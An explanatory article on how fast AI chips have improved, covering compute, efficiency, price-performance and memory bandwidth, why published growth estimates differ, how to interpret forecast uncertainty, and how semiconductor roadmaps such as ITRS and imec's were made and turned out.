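# Expert forecasts of AI hardware progress and how to interpret their uncertainty

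## What does a forecast of better AI chips predict?

A forecast of AI hardware progress predicts how much computation future AI chips will deliver, whether in total, per watt of electricity or per dollar. AI chips are processors built or mainly used for training AI models (adjusting their internal numbers to fit data) and for running them afterwards. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Chipmakers, engineers, AI developers and professional forecasters all make such predictions, and they disagree considerably, partly because they expect different futures and partly because they use "progress" to mean different quantities.

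### What an AI chip does

*All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers, describes a deep-learning model as essentially a series of matrix multiplications, which combine large grids of numbers using ordinary multiplication and addition. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs a chip performs each second. Nvidia's H100 chip can reach about 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers.

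Transistors, microscopic switches that are either on (1) or off (0), do this work. Circuits of many transistors store, add and multiply numbers. Nearly all of today's processors use the same silicon transistor technology, CMOS. CSET's *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from a Georgetown University research centre, explains that AI chips do this work better than ordinary computer processors (CPUs) because they do huge numbers of identical calculations at the same time, use less precise numbers and access memory faster.

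The number of transistors a designer can use depends on the process node, the generation of manufacturing technology used to make the chip. Nodes were once named after the smallest feature on the chip, so the smallest features on a 130-nanometre (nm) chip were 130 nm across. According to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026), the names have since become marketing labels, and nothing on a "2 nm" chip has to measure 2 nm. A new node still usually increases transistor density, the number of transistors in a given area of the chip.

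Designers can also make the chip bigger, up to a limit. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the largest single piece of silicon that current equipment can print at 858 square millimetres. To go beyond that size, chipmakers use advanced packaging, which joins several chips and memory stacks, side by side or on top of each other, so that they work as one processor.

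### Where the speed comes from

A chip works in steps timed by a clock, so its peak speed is its operations per clock cycle multiplied by its cycles per second. For example, the core of Google's TPU v5e contains four grids of 128 × 128 multiplying units, according to *How to Think About TPUs* in How To Scale Your Model. Each grid does 16,384 multiplications and as many additions per cycle, so the four together do about 131,000 operations per cycle. At roughly 1.5 billion cycles per second, that comes to 197 trillion FLOP/s, the chip's listed peak.

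More transistors allow more or larger grids. The later TPU v6e has grids of 256 × 256, and each does four times as much per cycle. A faster clock speeds up the existing grids but uses more power and produces more heat. *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, from the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, lists two versions of Nvidia's Blackwell chip. The B100 had to fit the 700-watt limit of older servers and offered 1,750 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s. The B200 used more power, ran at a higher clock speed and offered 2,250 trillion.

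The number format, or precision, is how many bits a chip uses for each number. Fewer bits allow more operations per second but represent values less exactly. The TPU v5e handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Epoch AI found that the same chips were on average about eight times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 32-bit, but much of that gain came from special matrix-multiplying circuits that work only with the shorter formats.

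Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move each second between its memory and its arithmetic circuits, also limits performance. An H100 moves 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it has to perform about 295 operations on every byte it fetches to stay busy at peak speed. When a language model writes for a single user, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each 16-bit number it fetches takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Since the number occupies two bytes, that is one operation per byte, and the chip runs at 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, a third of one percent of its peak. Serving about 300 users together largely solves this problem, because the chip uses each number it fetches for all of them.

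So a peak figure is an upper limit on a chip's performance. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns customers that memory bandwidth can limit a chip with high advertised FLOP/s. The textbook estimates that H100s usually reach only 80–85% of their claimed peak even under favourable conditions, and Epoch AI gives a range of 20% to 70% for training AI models.

### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

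Moore's law is the observation, later an industry target, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who went on to co-found Intel, projected in 1965 that the number would double every year for a decade, and in 1975 he changed the period to two years. No law of physics requires this doubling. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review explains that the cost of making a chip hardly depended on the number of components on it, so fitting in twice as many roughly halved the cost of each. TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore* notes that a new node used to cut lengths by 30%, which roughly halved the area of each transistor (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5).

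Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM formulated in 1974, is a companion rule that the power used by each square millimetre of chip stays constant as transistors shrink. A transistor's switching power is proportional to *C* × *V*² × *f*, where *C* is its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), *V* the voltage and *f* the clock frequency. Dividing all lengths by √2, about 1.4, also divides the capacitance and the voltage by 1.4 and lets the clock run 1.4 times as fast, so the power of each transistor halves. The same area then holds twice as many transistors, each 40% faster, and gives off no more heat than before. Christian Märtin, a computer scientist at Augsburg whom the chip company Rambus quotes on its blog, describes this as the pattern of each two-year generation.

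Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s, when transistors became so small that current leakage kept designers from lowering the voltage any further. Transistor counts kept rising, but clock speeds levelled off. *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* (Simons Foundation, 2020) dates this plateau to 2005.

### The quantities that people forecast

Forecasters mostly predict one of five things, including transistor density and memory bandwidth, both mentioned earlier. A third is peak FLOP/s per chip, the maximum number of floating-point operations the chip can perform per second. This figure means little unless the forecaster also gives the number format.

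FLOP per joule is the number of operations performed per joule of energy. It equals FLOP/s per watt, since a watt is one joule per second. It depends only partly on the transistors. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) estimates that one multiply-and-add uses 0.1 to 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in the arithmetic circuits alone, while the whole system uses 10 to 100 picojoules per operation. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) attributes most of the energy used in both training and running models to fetching data from memory outside the chip.

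Price-performance is computing performance per dollar, and it depends on which price the forecaster uses. This may be the chip's purchase price, its rental price or the cost of the whole system. Where Epoch AI could find a purchase price, it spread that price over two years of use. Otherwise, it took a cloud rental price and subtracted an assumed 40% profit margin. Price-performance also depends on the number format. In Epoch AI's data, an AMD gaming card had the best price-performance for 32-bit arithmetic, but an Nvidia card gave about ten times as many operations per dollar for 4-bit arithmetic.

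A hypothetical example shows how much these measures can diverge. The older chip is a single piece of silicon that draws 500 watts and costs $20,000. Two years later, its maker releases a chip that joins two pieces of that size in one package, draws 1,000 watts and costs $30,000.

| Quantity | Older chip | Newer chip | Change | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density (million per mm²) | 100 | 120 | 1.2× | 10% |
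| Peak 16-bit FLOP/s | 1,000 trillion | 3,000 trillion | 3× | 73% |
| FLOP per joule | 2 trillion | 3 trillion | 1.5× | 22% |
| Price-performance (FLOP/s per dollar) | 50 billion | 100 billion | 2× | 41% |
| Memory bandwidth (bytes/s) | 4 trillion | 7 trillion | 1.75× | 32% |

The maker can truthfully advertise a threefold gain in 16-bit speed. If the newer chip runs 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, a less careful advertisement could compare its 8-bit speed with the older chip's 16-bit speed and claim a sixfold gain. A customer whose programs are limited by memory gets 1.75 times the speed, and one whose building has a fixed supply of electricity gets 1.5 times the computation. An accurate forecast of density would have predicted a 1.2-fold increase.

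Real chips also improve by different amounts on different measures. In January 2026 NVIDIA compared its Rubin chip with Blackwell, the previous generation. By the company's figures, Rubin has 1.6 times the transistors and 2.8 times the memory bandwidth. For 4-bit arithmetic it is 3.5 times as fast in training and 5 times as fast in running models, though the last figure relies on a new compression feature. On one kind of 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use, Rubin is slower than Blackwell, at 33 trillion FLOP/s against 40 trillion.

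### Growth rates and doubling times

Some forecasters give growth per year and others a doubling time, the time in which a steadily growing quantity doubles. With yearly growth *g* written as a fraction (0.2 for 20%), the conversions are:

- doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*)
- *g* = 2^(1 ÷ doubling time) − 1

| Growth per year | Doubling time | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
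| 20% | 3.8 years | 2.5× | 6.2× |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 3.7× | 14× |
| 41% | 2.0 years | 5.7× | 32× |
| 50% | 1.7 years | 7.6× | 58× |

The gap between 20% and 50% annual improvement is easy to overlook because chips improving at the faster rate are only a quarter better after one year, but after ten years they are more than nine times better. Doubling times of two years and two and a half years also sound alike, but they lead to 32-fold and 16-fold growth over a decade.

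The conversion also helps uncover a writer's assumptions. CSET equates the efficiency gain from an AI chip a thousand times as efficient as a CPU with 26 years of CPU improvement under Moore's law. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, so CSET assumed that efficiency doubles about every 2.6 years, or grows 30% a year, which is slower than the textbook doubling every two years.

### Ranges, and how to check them

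Careful forecasters attach probabilities because a single number doesn't show how wrong it might be. For example, a forecaster might give a 90% chance that the fastest AI chip on sale in 2030 will reach between 5,000 and 20,000 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s. This probability range is also a prediction interval because it is meant to contain a future value.

Many published ranges show only how precisely data on past chips determine the past trend. Epoch AI, for example, estimates that 32-bit speed doubles every 2.1 to 2.6 years. It got this range by drawing a thousand random samples from the same 45 chips and refitting the trend to each. Extended over ten years, the range implies growth by a factor of 14 to 27. A prediction interval would have to be wider, because individual chips scatter around the trend and the trend may change.

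Calibration is the match between stated and actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 90% intervals for twenty unrelated quantities, about eighteen of the true values will fall inside them. A score of sixteen would not be worrying, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores sixteen or fewer about 13% of the time. But she would score twelve or fewer only about once in 2,400 attempts, so a score of twelve means that the forecaster's intervals are too narrow. This test depends on the quantities being unrelated, which matters a lot for chips because twenty forecasts about the same process node can all fail for one reason, and then they amount to little more than one test.

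### Forecasts, targets and conditional projections

A forecast is what its author expects to happen, a target is what somebody intends to bring about, and a conditional projection is what would follow if some assumption held. All three can be written as a number with a date, and readers often mix them up.

Nvidia's plans are an example of targets. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputing hardware, records that the company promised a chip called Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027, with 100,000 trillion 4-bit FLOP/s. That figure is informative because Nvidia has committed engineers and money to reaching it, but the company also has customers and investors to impress, and it attached no probability. Companies also revise such plans. Lockwood notes that the specifications of a 576-GPU Rubin system changed after Nvidia's chief executive presented them in 2025. A roadmap is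 a published and dated plan of the chip technologies that an industry body, research centre or company expects or intends to deliver, and it often mixes targets with forecasts. "If density keeps doubling every three years, chips in 2032 will have four times the density of chips in 2026" is a conditional projection, and its arithmetic stays correct even if density stalls next year. To turn it into a forecast, someone has to say how likely the condition is.

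The people who make these statements know different parts of the field. Chip designers know the next product well. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, reports that they design for one particular process node and spend a year or longer on it. Process engineers at the chip factories see further ahead, and Samsung, TSMC and Intel all have roadmaps to nodes with names below 2 nm, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Design Shifts As Fundamental Laws Run Out Of Steam*. Device physicists can say where a material or transistor design runs into a limit, but they have no special knowledge of what customers will pay. AI developers know what share of a chip's peak performance their programs reach and what they paid in privately negotiated deals, while outsiders mostly have to guess both. Trend analysts such as Epoch AI have the long record of past chips but know little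 about what is still in the laboratory. Generalists also make forecasts. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* invited readers to answer questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, and some studies recruit superforecasters, generalists chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Generalists know less about chips than the engineers do but have more practice at assigning probabilities. To get specialists' judgements as probabilities or ranges, researchers use a structured procedure called expert elicitation.

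## How fast have AI chips improved, and why do the measurements differ?

Since about 2007, the price-performance of AI chips has probably grown by 30% to 50% a year. Their raw speed has grown faster, and their memory much more slowly. Published estimates differ mostly because researchers use different chips, number formats and prices. The two most recent studies of price-performance nearly agree when both treat inflation the same way.

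### Performance per dollar since 2023

In August 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, a doubling time of 1.7 years. The estimate covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter, Epoch AI added up the peak performance of all the chips sold and divided it by what buyers had spent on them, in 2025 dollars. The average therefore weights each chip by its share of total spending.

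The 24 chips support different number formats, so Epoch AI multiplied each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and one that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second both score 16,000 trillion "bit-operations" per second. By this measure, a dollar bought about 560 billion bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025.

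The 49% estimate (90% interval: 36% to 66%) comes from fitting a steady growth rate to twelve quarters of data. But performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, when about 70% of spending still went to Nvidia's H100 and H200. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which accounted for 79% of spending by the end of 2025.

A growth rate estimated from a three-year record with one big jump is unreliable. Comparing only the first and last quarters, for example, gives 40% a year rather than 49%. A longer comparison supports the higher rate. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's P100 from 2016, which also works out to 49% a year.

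### Nvidia's data-centre chips since 2007

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), by Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT, goes back further but covers only one company. They collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. For each specification, they fitted the curve *Y* = *α* × e^(*βt*), where *Y* is its value and *t* is the release year. The annual growth rate is e^*β* − 1. Each GPU model counts once, however many Nvidia sold.

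Peak 16-bit speed grew 62% a year, doubling every 1.4 years, and peak 32-bit speed grew 51% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. Memory capacity and bandwidth both grew about 23% a year and took more than three years to double.

Launch prices also rose, by about 15% a year, so speed per dollar grew more slowly than speed itself, by 41% a year for 16-bit (1.62 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.41) and 31% for 32-bit. Rated power rose by only about 5% a year, so speed per watt improved faster than speed per dollar. For the fastest GPU of each year, 16-bit speed per watt grew 55% a year, even though the rated power of these top models rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025.

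Customers whose programs spend most of their time waiting for memory did much worse. Memory bandwidth per dollar grew just 7.8% a year, which means it doubles about every nine years. The number of 16-bit operations a program must perform on each byte to keep a GPU busy grew by 32.5% a year.

### Earlier estimates

Grace (2017), writing for the research group AI Impacts, found that the price of computing was falling more slowly in the 2010s than before. A tenfold drop had been taking about four years and was now taking about twelve. At the slower rate, the computing power a dollar buys grows 21% a year, doubling every 3.6 years. Grace used theoretical GPU speeds listed on Wikipedia and benchmark results from the company Passmark. She warned that her sources contradicted each other and that, over a few years, the errors could hide a threefold improvement.

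Epoch AI made another estimate in 2022 with more data, merging two existing datasets into a list of 470 GPUs from AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. It found that 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72), equivalent to growth of 33% a year. For 26 GPUs that machine-learning researchers commonly used, the doubling time was 2.07 years. Epoch AI suspected that this faster rate partly reflected researchers moving to better GPUs over time, so it settled on about 2.5 years for GPUs in general and called anything below 2 years implausible.

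Epoch AI's own estimate in 2026 was 1.7 years. This figure measures something different from the 2022 study, so it doesn't show that the study was wrong. The 2022 study covered GPUs of all kinds, most of them not used for AI, and measured ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia had meanwhile put most of its effort into special circuits, introduced in 2017, that multiply matrices in shorter number formats. Both 2026 studies count those circuits. Epoch AI's newer series also leaves out gaming cards and gives the most weight to the chips on which AI companies spend the most.

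### Which chips to count

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared their growth rates with those in Epoch AI's earlier work, which covered a broader set of about 170 devices:

| Annual growth | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | Epoch AI's broader set |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 36% |
| 32-bit speed | 51% | 28% |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% | 30% |
| 32-bit speed per dollar | 31% | 30% |

They give two reasons for the gaps. Epoch AI included many devices that few people use, and it analysed the matrix circuits separately from the ordinary ones, whereas they used whichever was faster on each GPU. In the last row, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs gained 32-bit speed almost twice as fast as the broader set, but their speed per dollar improved at nearly the same rate. So, at least in 32-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's extra speed came with a matching rise in price.

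Looking only at the best chips has a similar effect. The 16-bit speed of each year's fastest Nvidia GPU grew 69% a year, compared with 62% for all Nvidia GPUs. But the fastest GPU's price also rose faster, by 23% a year compared with 15%, and its performance per dollar grew two to three percentage points more slowly.

Trade policy also affects measurements that weight chips by spending. Nvidia designed the H20 for export to China under American trade restrictions, and on Epoch AI's measure it offers about a third of an H100's performance per dollar. Buyers spent about $4 billion on H20s in the last quarter of 2024. Without them, average performance per dollar in that quarter would have been about 9% higher. A year later Epoch AI recorded no H20 sales, so a little of the measured improvement comes from a change in what Nvidia could sell in China.

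### Which number format to use

The number format alone can more than double an estimate. In a 2019 analysis listed in Epoch AI's 2022 study, Bergal estimated that GPU price-performance doubled every 4.4 years in 32-bit arithmetic, every 3.0 years in 16-bit arithmetic and every 1.8 years for a 16-bit operation that multiplies and adds in a single step. Epoch AI distrusted the last figure because it rested on only nine data points.

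New formats also produce gains that chipmakers can't repeat. Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used the 32-bit speed for older models. The arrival of 16-bit circuits in 2016 and matrix circuits in 2017 made the top GPUs roughly ten times as fast. A single tenfold gain, spread over 18 years, adds about 14% a year. Without it, the top GPUs' annual growth would have been about 48% rather than 69%. Epoch AI's 2023 study of AI chips similarly equated the average gain from shorter formats and their special circuits with three to nine years of ordinary progress. The version of "Huang's law" that Nvidia presented in 2024 compares the 16-bit speed of an old chip with the 4-bit speed of a new one, which gives a much higher rate of 138% a year.

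Multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits, as Epoch AI now does, removes most of this problem, because halving the bits usually doubles the speed. The newest Blackwell chips are an exception. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the B300, a close relative of the GB300, at 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, about three times as many. Its score is therefore 36,000 trillion bit-operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic and 56,000 trillion in 4-bit arithmetic.

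Epoch AI appears to have used the 4-bit figure. It describes the GB300 as roughly 200 times as powerful as the P100. The P100 performs 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 300 trillion bit-operations, and 200 times that is 60,000 trillion. A buyer who needs at least 8 bits gets about 1.5 times as much performance per dollar from a GB300 as from an H100, compared with 2.33 times in Epoch AI's table.

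### Whose price to use

Epoch AI's table compares chips by peak performance per dollar, with the H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000 set to 1. In the last quarter of 2025, the GB300 scores 2.33 and Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88, which makes Google's chip look about 2.5 times as good as the GB300. Matching one H100's peak performance would take about $11,200 of GB300s ($26,000 ÷ 2.33) or $4,400 of TPUs ($26,000 ÷ 5.88).

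However, Nvidia's price includes its profit on chips it sells to other companies, whereas the TPU price includes no profit for Google. Google had the v6e made mainly for its own data centres and for renting out, so Epoch AI estimated what Google pays its manufacturing partners, including their profit. Epoch AI acknowledges that this makes the TPU look better in the comparison, but doesn't estimate by how much.

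The size of the effect depends on the profit margin Google would want if it sold the chip. If the margin were a share *m* of the sale price, the price would be the procurement cost divided by (1 − *m*), and the v6e's score would fall to 5.88 × (1 − *m*). At a 50% margin it would score 2.94, still ahead of the GB300. At 60% it would score 2.35, level with the GB300, so a margin of that size is enough to explain the TPU's whole lead. At 75% it would score 1.47 and fall behind.

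The right price to use depends on the question. Procurement cost is better for estimating how cheaply Google can train its own models, but it is a poor guide to what a university or start-up could buy. The choice hardly affects the 49% growth rate, because the v6e accounted for less than 3% of spending in late 2025.

Nvidia's prices are uncertain too. The company usually doesn't publish retail prices for its best data-centre GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own deals. Del Sozzo and colleagues found launch prices for only 68 of their 102 GPUs. Epoch AI relied on reported transactions, executives' statements and the value of known orders. It used one price per chip for the whole period, except for the H100 and H200, whose price it lowered from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Both methods miss most later discounts.

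Inflation also accounts for part of the gap between the studies. On Epoch AI's measure, the H100's performance per dollar rose by 25% between early 2023 and late 2025, although the chip stayed the same. A price cut raised it by about 15%, and general inflation raised it by another 8% because a dollar was worth less in 2025 than in 2023. Without the inflation adjustment, Epoch AI's overall growth rate falls from 49% to 45%. Del Sozzo and colleagues didn't adjust their prices, so their 41% should be compared with the 45%. The remaining difference is small, given that the two studies cover different periods and chips and measure speed differently.

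### Peak speed and achieved speed

All the growth rates so far, apart from Grace's benchmark results, describe peak speeds from specification sheets. Nvidia calculates these for a clock speed that a chip can sustain only briefly before it gets too hot. The chip's rated power is usually about two-thirds of the most it can draw. Peak speed and the speed programs actually reach would grow at the same rate only if programs always reached the same share of the peak. That share changes as chips change, and it changes differently for different programs.

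Li (2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Inference means running a trained model, and the index accounts for memory and communication between chips. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the method in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when AI agents (models that work through long tasks in many steps) are using it. Each request includes 262,000 tokens of earlier text, already processed and stored, and about 1,000 new tokens. Memory matters a great deal because the chips have to hold the stored text and keep reading it.

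By this measure, one GB300 is equivalent to eight H200s. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and the GB300's peak 8-bit speed is only a little over twice the H200's. The index leaves out prices, but Epoch AI's other figures imply that a GB300 costs about one and a half times as much as an H200. If so, it serves roughly five times as many agents per dollar, about double the improvement that its peak performance suggests.

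Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with sales data. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the total capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold when measured by serving agents' requests (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1) and 2.6-fold when measured in peak 8-bit operations. These figures aren't comparable with the 49% because they include growth in the number of chips. Dividing the first by the second gives the change per unit of peak speed: the world's AI chips could serve about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. Much of that gain came from the switch to Blackwell, and Epoch AI expects the next step, from the GB300 to Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, to bring a gain of about 2.2 times per chip.

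The index still measures the hardware's potential performance and doesn't account for software quality. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half of the calculated throughput.

Benchmarks of achieved speed show even larger differences between chips. AgentPerf, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures how many agents a system can serve per megawatt of power while giving each one 20 tokens a second. Forkast reports that a rack of 72 GB300 chips served 91,507 agents per megawatt, about 20 times as many as H200s, a result that NVIDIA also advertises. A system with eight of AMD's MI355X chips served 3,551, although Del Sozzo and colleagues list the MI355X as 12% faster than the B300 in peak 16-bit arithmetic. The comparison is a bit unfair to AMD, because Artificial Analysis set up that system itself and AMD's engineers might have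 got more out of it. Even so, the peak speeds would not have predicted a 26-fold gap.

Achieved speeds would be a better basis for a growth rate than peak speeds if a long record of them existed. Del Sozzo and colleagues used peak figures partly because no AI benchmark covers GPUs all the way from 2007 to 2025. Benchmark results also go out of date quickly as software improves, and SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* warns that companies often submit software written specially for the test.

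### What each rate measures

The table converts the main results to annual growth. Unless a row mentions achieved or modelled performance, the speeds are peak speeds.

| Source | Growth per year | Doubling time | What grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 49% | 1.7 years | Bit-operations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar, averaged over spending on AI chips, 2023–2025 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 62% | 1.4 years | 16-bit speed of Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 |
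| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 51% | 1.7 years | 32-bit speed of the same GPUs |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 41% | 2.0 years | 16-bit speed per dollar of launch price, without adjustment for inflation |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 31% | 2.5 years | 32-bit speed per dollar of launch price, without adjustment for inflation |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 55% | 1.6 years | 16-bit speed per watt of each year's fastest Nvidia GPU |
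| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 23% | 3.4 years | Memory bandwidth of Nvidia data-centre GPUs |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 26% | 3.0 years | 32-bit speed per watt of AI chips, without matrix circuits, 2010–2023 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 33% | 2.5 years | 32-bit speed per dollar of 470 GPUs of all kinds, 2006–2021 |
| Grace | 21% | 3.6 years | Computing per dollar in the years before 2017, from theoretical GPU speeds and achieved benchmark results |
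| Li | 360% | 5 months | Modelled capacity of all AI chips sold to date to serve agents, mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
| Li | 160% | 9 months | 8-bit speed of all AI chips sold to date, mid-2025 to mid-2026 |

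## How do chipmakers forecast progress, and how have their roadmaps turned out?

Chipmakers forecast mainly through roadmaps. Engineers choose a target rate of improvement, usually that of Moore's law, and work out which dimensions, materials and machines they would need each year to sustain it. Since the 1990s, chipmakers have mostly reached the planned transistor sizes on time or early, at least judging by the names of their process nodes. But they fell far short of the planned clock speeds, and engineers were repeatedly wrong about how factories would print future chips.

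### How a roadmap is made

The 2001 *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS), for example, was the work of 839 volunteers from chipmakers, their suppliers, universities and research institutes in the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Europe.

A central committee began with customers' expectation that a chip would do twice as much every two years for the same price. That means the cost of each function falls by 29% a year (1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.29), which the committee treated as the rate the industry had to maintain.

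It then set the sizes by assuming that lengths would shrink by the usual 30% every three years, from 90 nm in 2004 to 65 nm in 2007, 45 nm in 2010, 32 nm in 2013 and 22 nm in 2016. These were real lengths, half the distance from one wire to the next in a memory chip.

Twelve working groups then worked out what these sizes required in their own fields, such as design, wiring and testing. One example was the thin insulating layer under a transistor's gate, the electrode that switches the transistor on and off. Shorter gates need thinner layers, but a layer thinner than 2 nm leaks too much current for many battery-powered devices. The groups concluded that low-power chips might need a different insulating material by around 2005.

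The groups coloured each number in their tables. White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, yellow that they knew of one, and red that nobody knew of one that could be manufactured. Engineers called the red area the "Red Brick Wall". In the 1999 edition it began at 2005, and two years later the groups thought the industry could reach it as early as 2003. They warned that the industry might meet some red numbers late and others never, and that it "would be a serious mistake" to treat them all as certain.

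The tables therefore mix forecasts with targets, and they give no probabilities. They also lean towards optimism on purpose, as the ITRS committee explained that it set ambitious top-level targets partly to balance the working groups' tendency to be conservative. The dates mark when the first two companies would each make 10,000 parts a month, and most manufacturers would follow later, if at all.

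### From the US roadmaps to the IRDS

American chipmakers started making joint roadmaps when they were losing ground to Japan, which overtook the United States in semiconductor market share in the mid-1980s. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes the early years from inside SEMATECH, an American research consortium that held its first roadmap workshops in 1987. In 1991, nearly a hundred experts met to plan a billion-bit memory chip for 2000, about one generation earlier than expected. Many in the industry thought this was technically possible but doubted it was worth the money.

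The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, produced the first full 15-year roadmap in 1992, with Gordon Moore as chair. For the 1994 edition, the organisers assumed that chip complexity would keep quadrupling every three years until 2010. This meant doubling every 18 months, faster than Moore had forecast in 1975. Many experts objected, according to Spencer and Seidel, but the participants couldn't agree on when or how progress would slow, so they kept the old rate. The roadmap's most important assumption was therefore a default rather than an agreed estimate of how likely the trend was to continue.

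The Americans invited the other four regions to join in 1998, and the roadmap became the ITRS. *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, Kyu's study of the successive editions, records that the ITRS ended in 2015. Its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), published its first report in 2017.

The IRDS has had less influence. In *FinFETを超えるGAA構造の威力！ Samsung推進のMBCFETが実現する高性能チップの未来*, 大原 (2026) reported that the 2024 edition was still unfinished in January 2026 and that few people consult the IRDS. He instead used a roadmap from imec, a Belgian research centre. One likely reason for the decline is that the industry has fewer companies left to coordinate. According to Kyu, the cost of a chip factory doubled about every four years and reached $14 billion in 2015. Only the largest companies can pay that every few years.

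### Why a roadmap partly causes what it predicts

A new process node needs printing machines, chemicals, measuring instruments and design software at the same time, mostly from different companies. A supplier has nobody to sell to if it is ready three years before the others, and loses the market if it is three years late. Suppliers can all plan around a published date, which makes the node more likely to arrive on that date.

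Spencer and Seidel report that the American government used the roadmap to help decide which semiconductor research to fund, and that SEMATECH organised its programmes around the roadmap's list of technologies. The 1992 roadmap showed that the industry was neglecting design, testing and packaging, so SEMATECH's board started new work on them in 1993.

The warnings also influence events, but they make the predicted problem less likely to stop progress. In 2001 the engineers marked the size of a memory cell (the circuit that stores one bit in DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory) in red from 2013 onwards. This gave researchers 12 years' notice that ordinary shrinking would fail, so they started early on alternatives. Kyu reports that they had a solution by 2007, a radically different transistor structure, and that the industry had overcome the problem by 2013. Someone who counted only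 the problems that stopped progress would call this a false alarm, although the warning probably helped to bring about the solution.

Nobody knows how strong these effects are, because we can't observe how the 1990s would have gone without a roadmap. Moore's law had held for about 25 years before the first one, so it can't have depended on roadmaps from the start. Kyu began with the hypothesis that roadmaps played a significant role, but found that they didn't specify who would do the research or who would fund it. He compares them to advice from expert consultants. Putting a target on the roadmap also didn't guarantee that the industry would meet it. Chipmakers missed the ITRS targets for clock speed by a wide margin, though the same organisation had set them in the same way as its other targets.

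### What the current roadmaps promise

In May 2026 imec presented a new roadmap developed with TSMC, Intel, Samsung, Nvidia, AMD and ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. Its node names use ångströms, or tenths of a nanometre, so A14 is "1.4 nm" and A3 is "0.3 nm".

The physical dimensions of transistors hardly shrink any more. In today's 2 nm generation, the gates of neighbouring transistors are about 48 nm apart, according to *0.3奈米技術 2038年實現…台積龍頭地位難撼動* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. imec expects this spacing to fall to 45 nm for A14 in 2028 and 42 nm for A10 around 2030, then stay the same for years.

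Further gains have to come from shrinking the circuit's other dimension, the height of the standard cells (small ready-made blocks of transistors) that designers use to build logic. The biggest planned change is the complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), which stacks the two types of transistor used in CMOS circuits, n-type and p-type. These now sit side by side, so stacking them saves space on the chip's surface.

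The German blog post *Imecs Chip-Roadmap bis 2041*, from Blogspan, lists the planned dimensions. Multiplying the spacing by the cell height gives a rough measure of the area a logic circuit needs, and the last column shows what this implies for density.

| Node | Expected year | Transistor spacing | Cell height | Logic density (A10 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1.0 |
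| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 1.5 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 2.1 |

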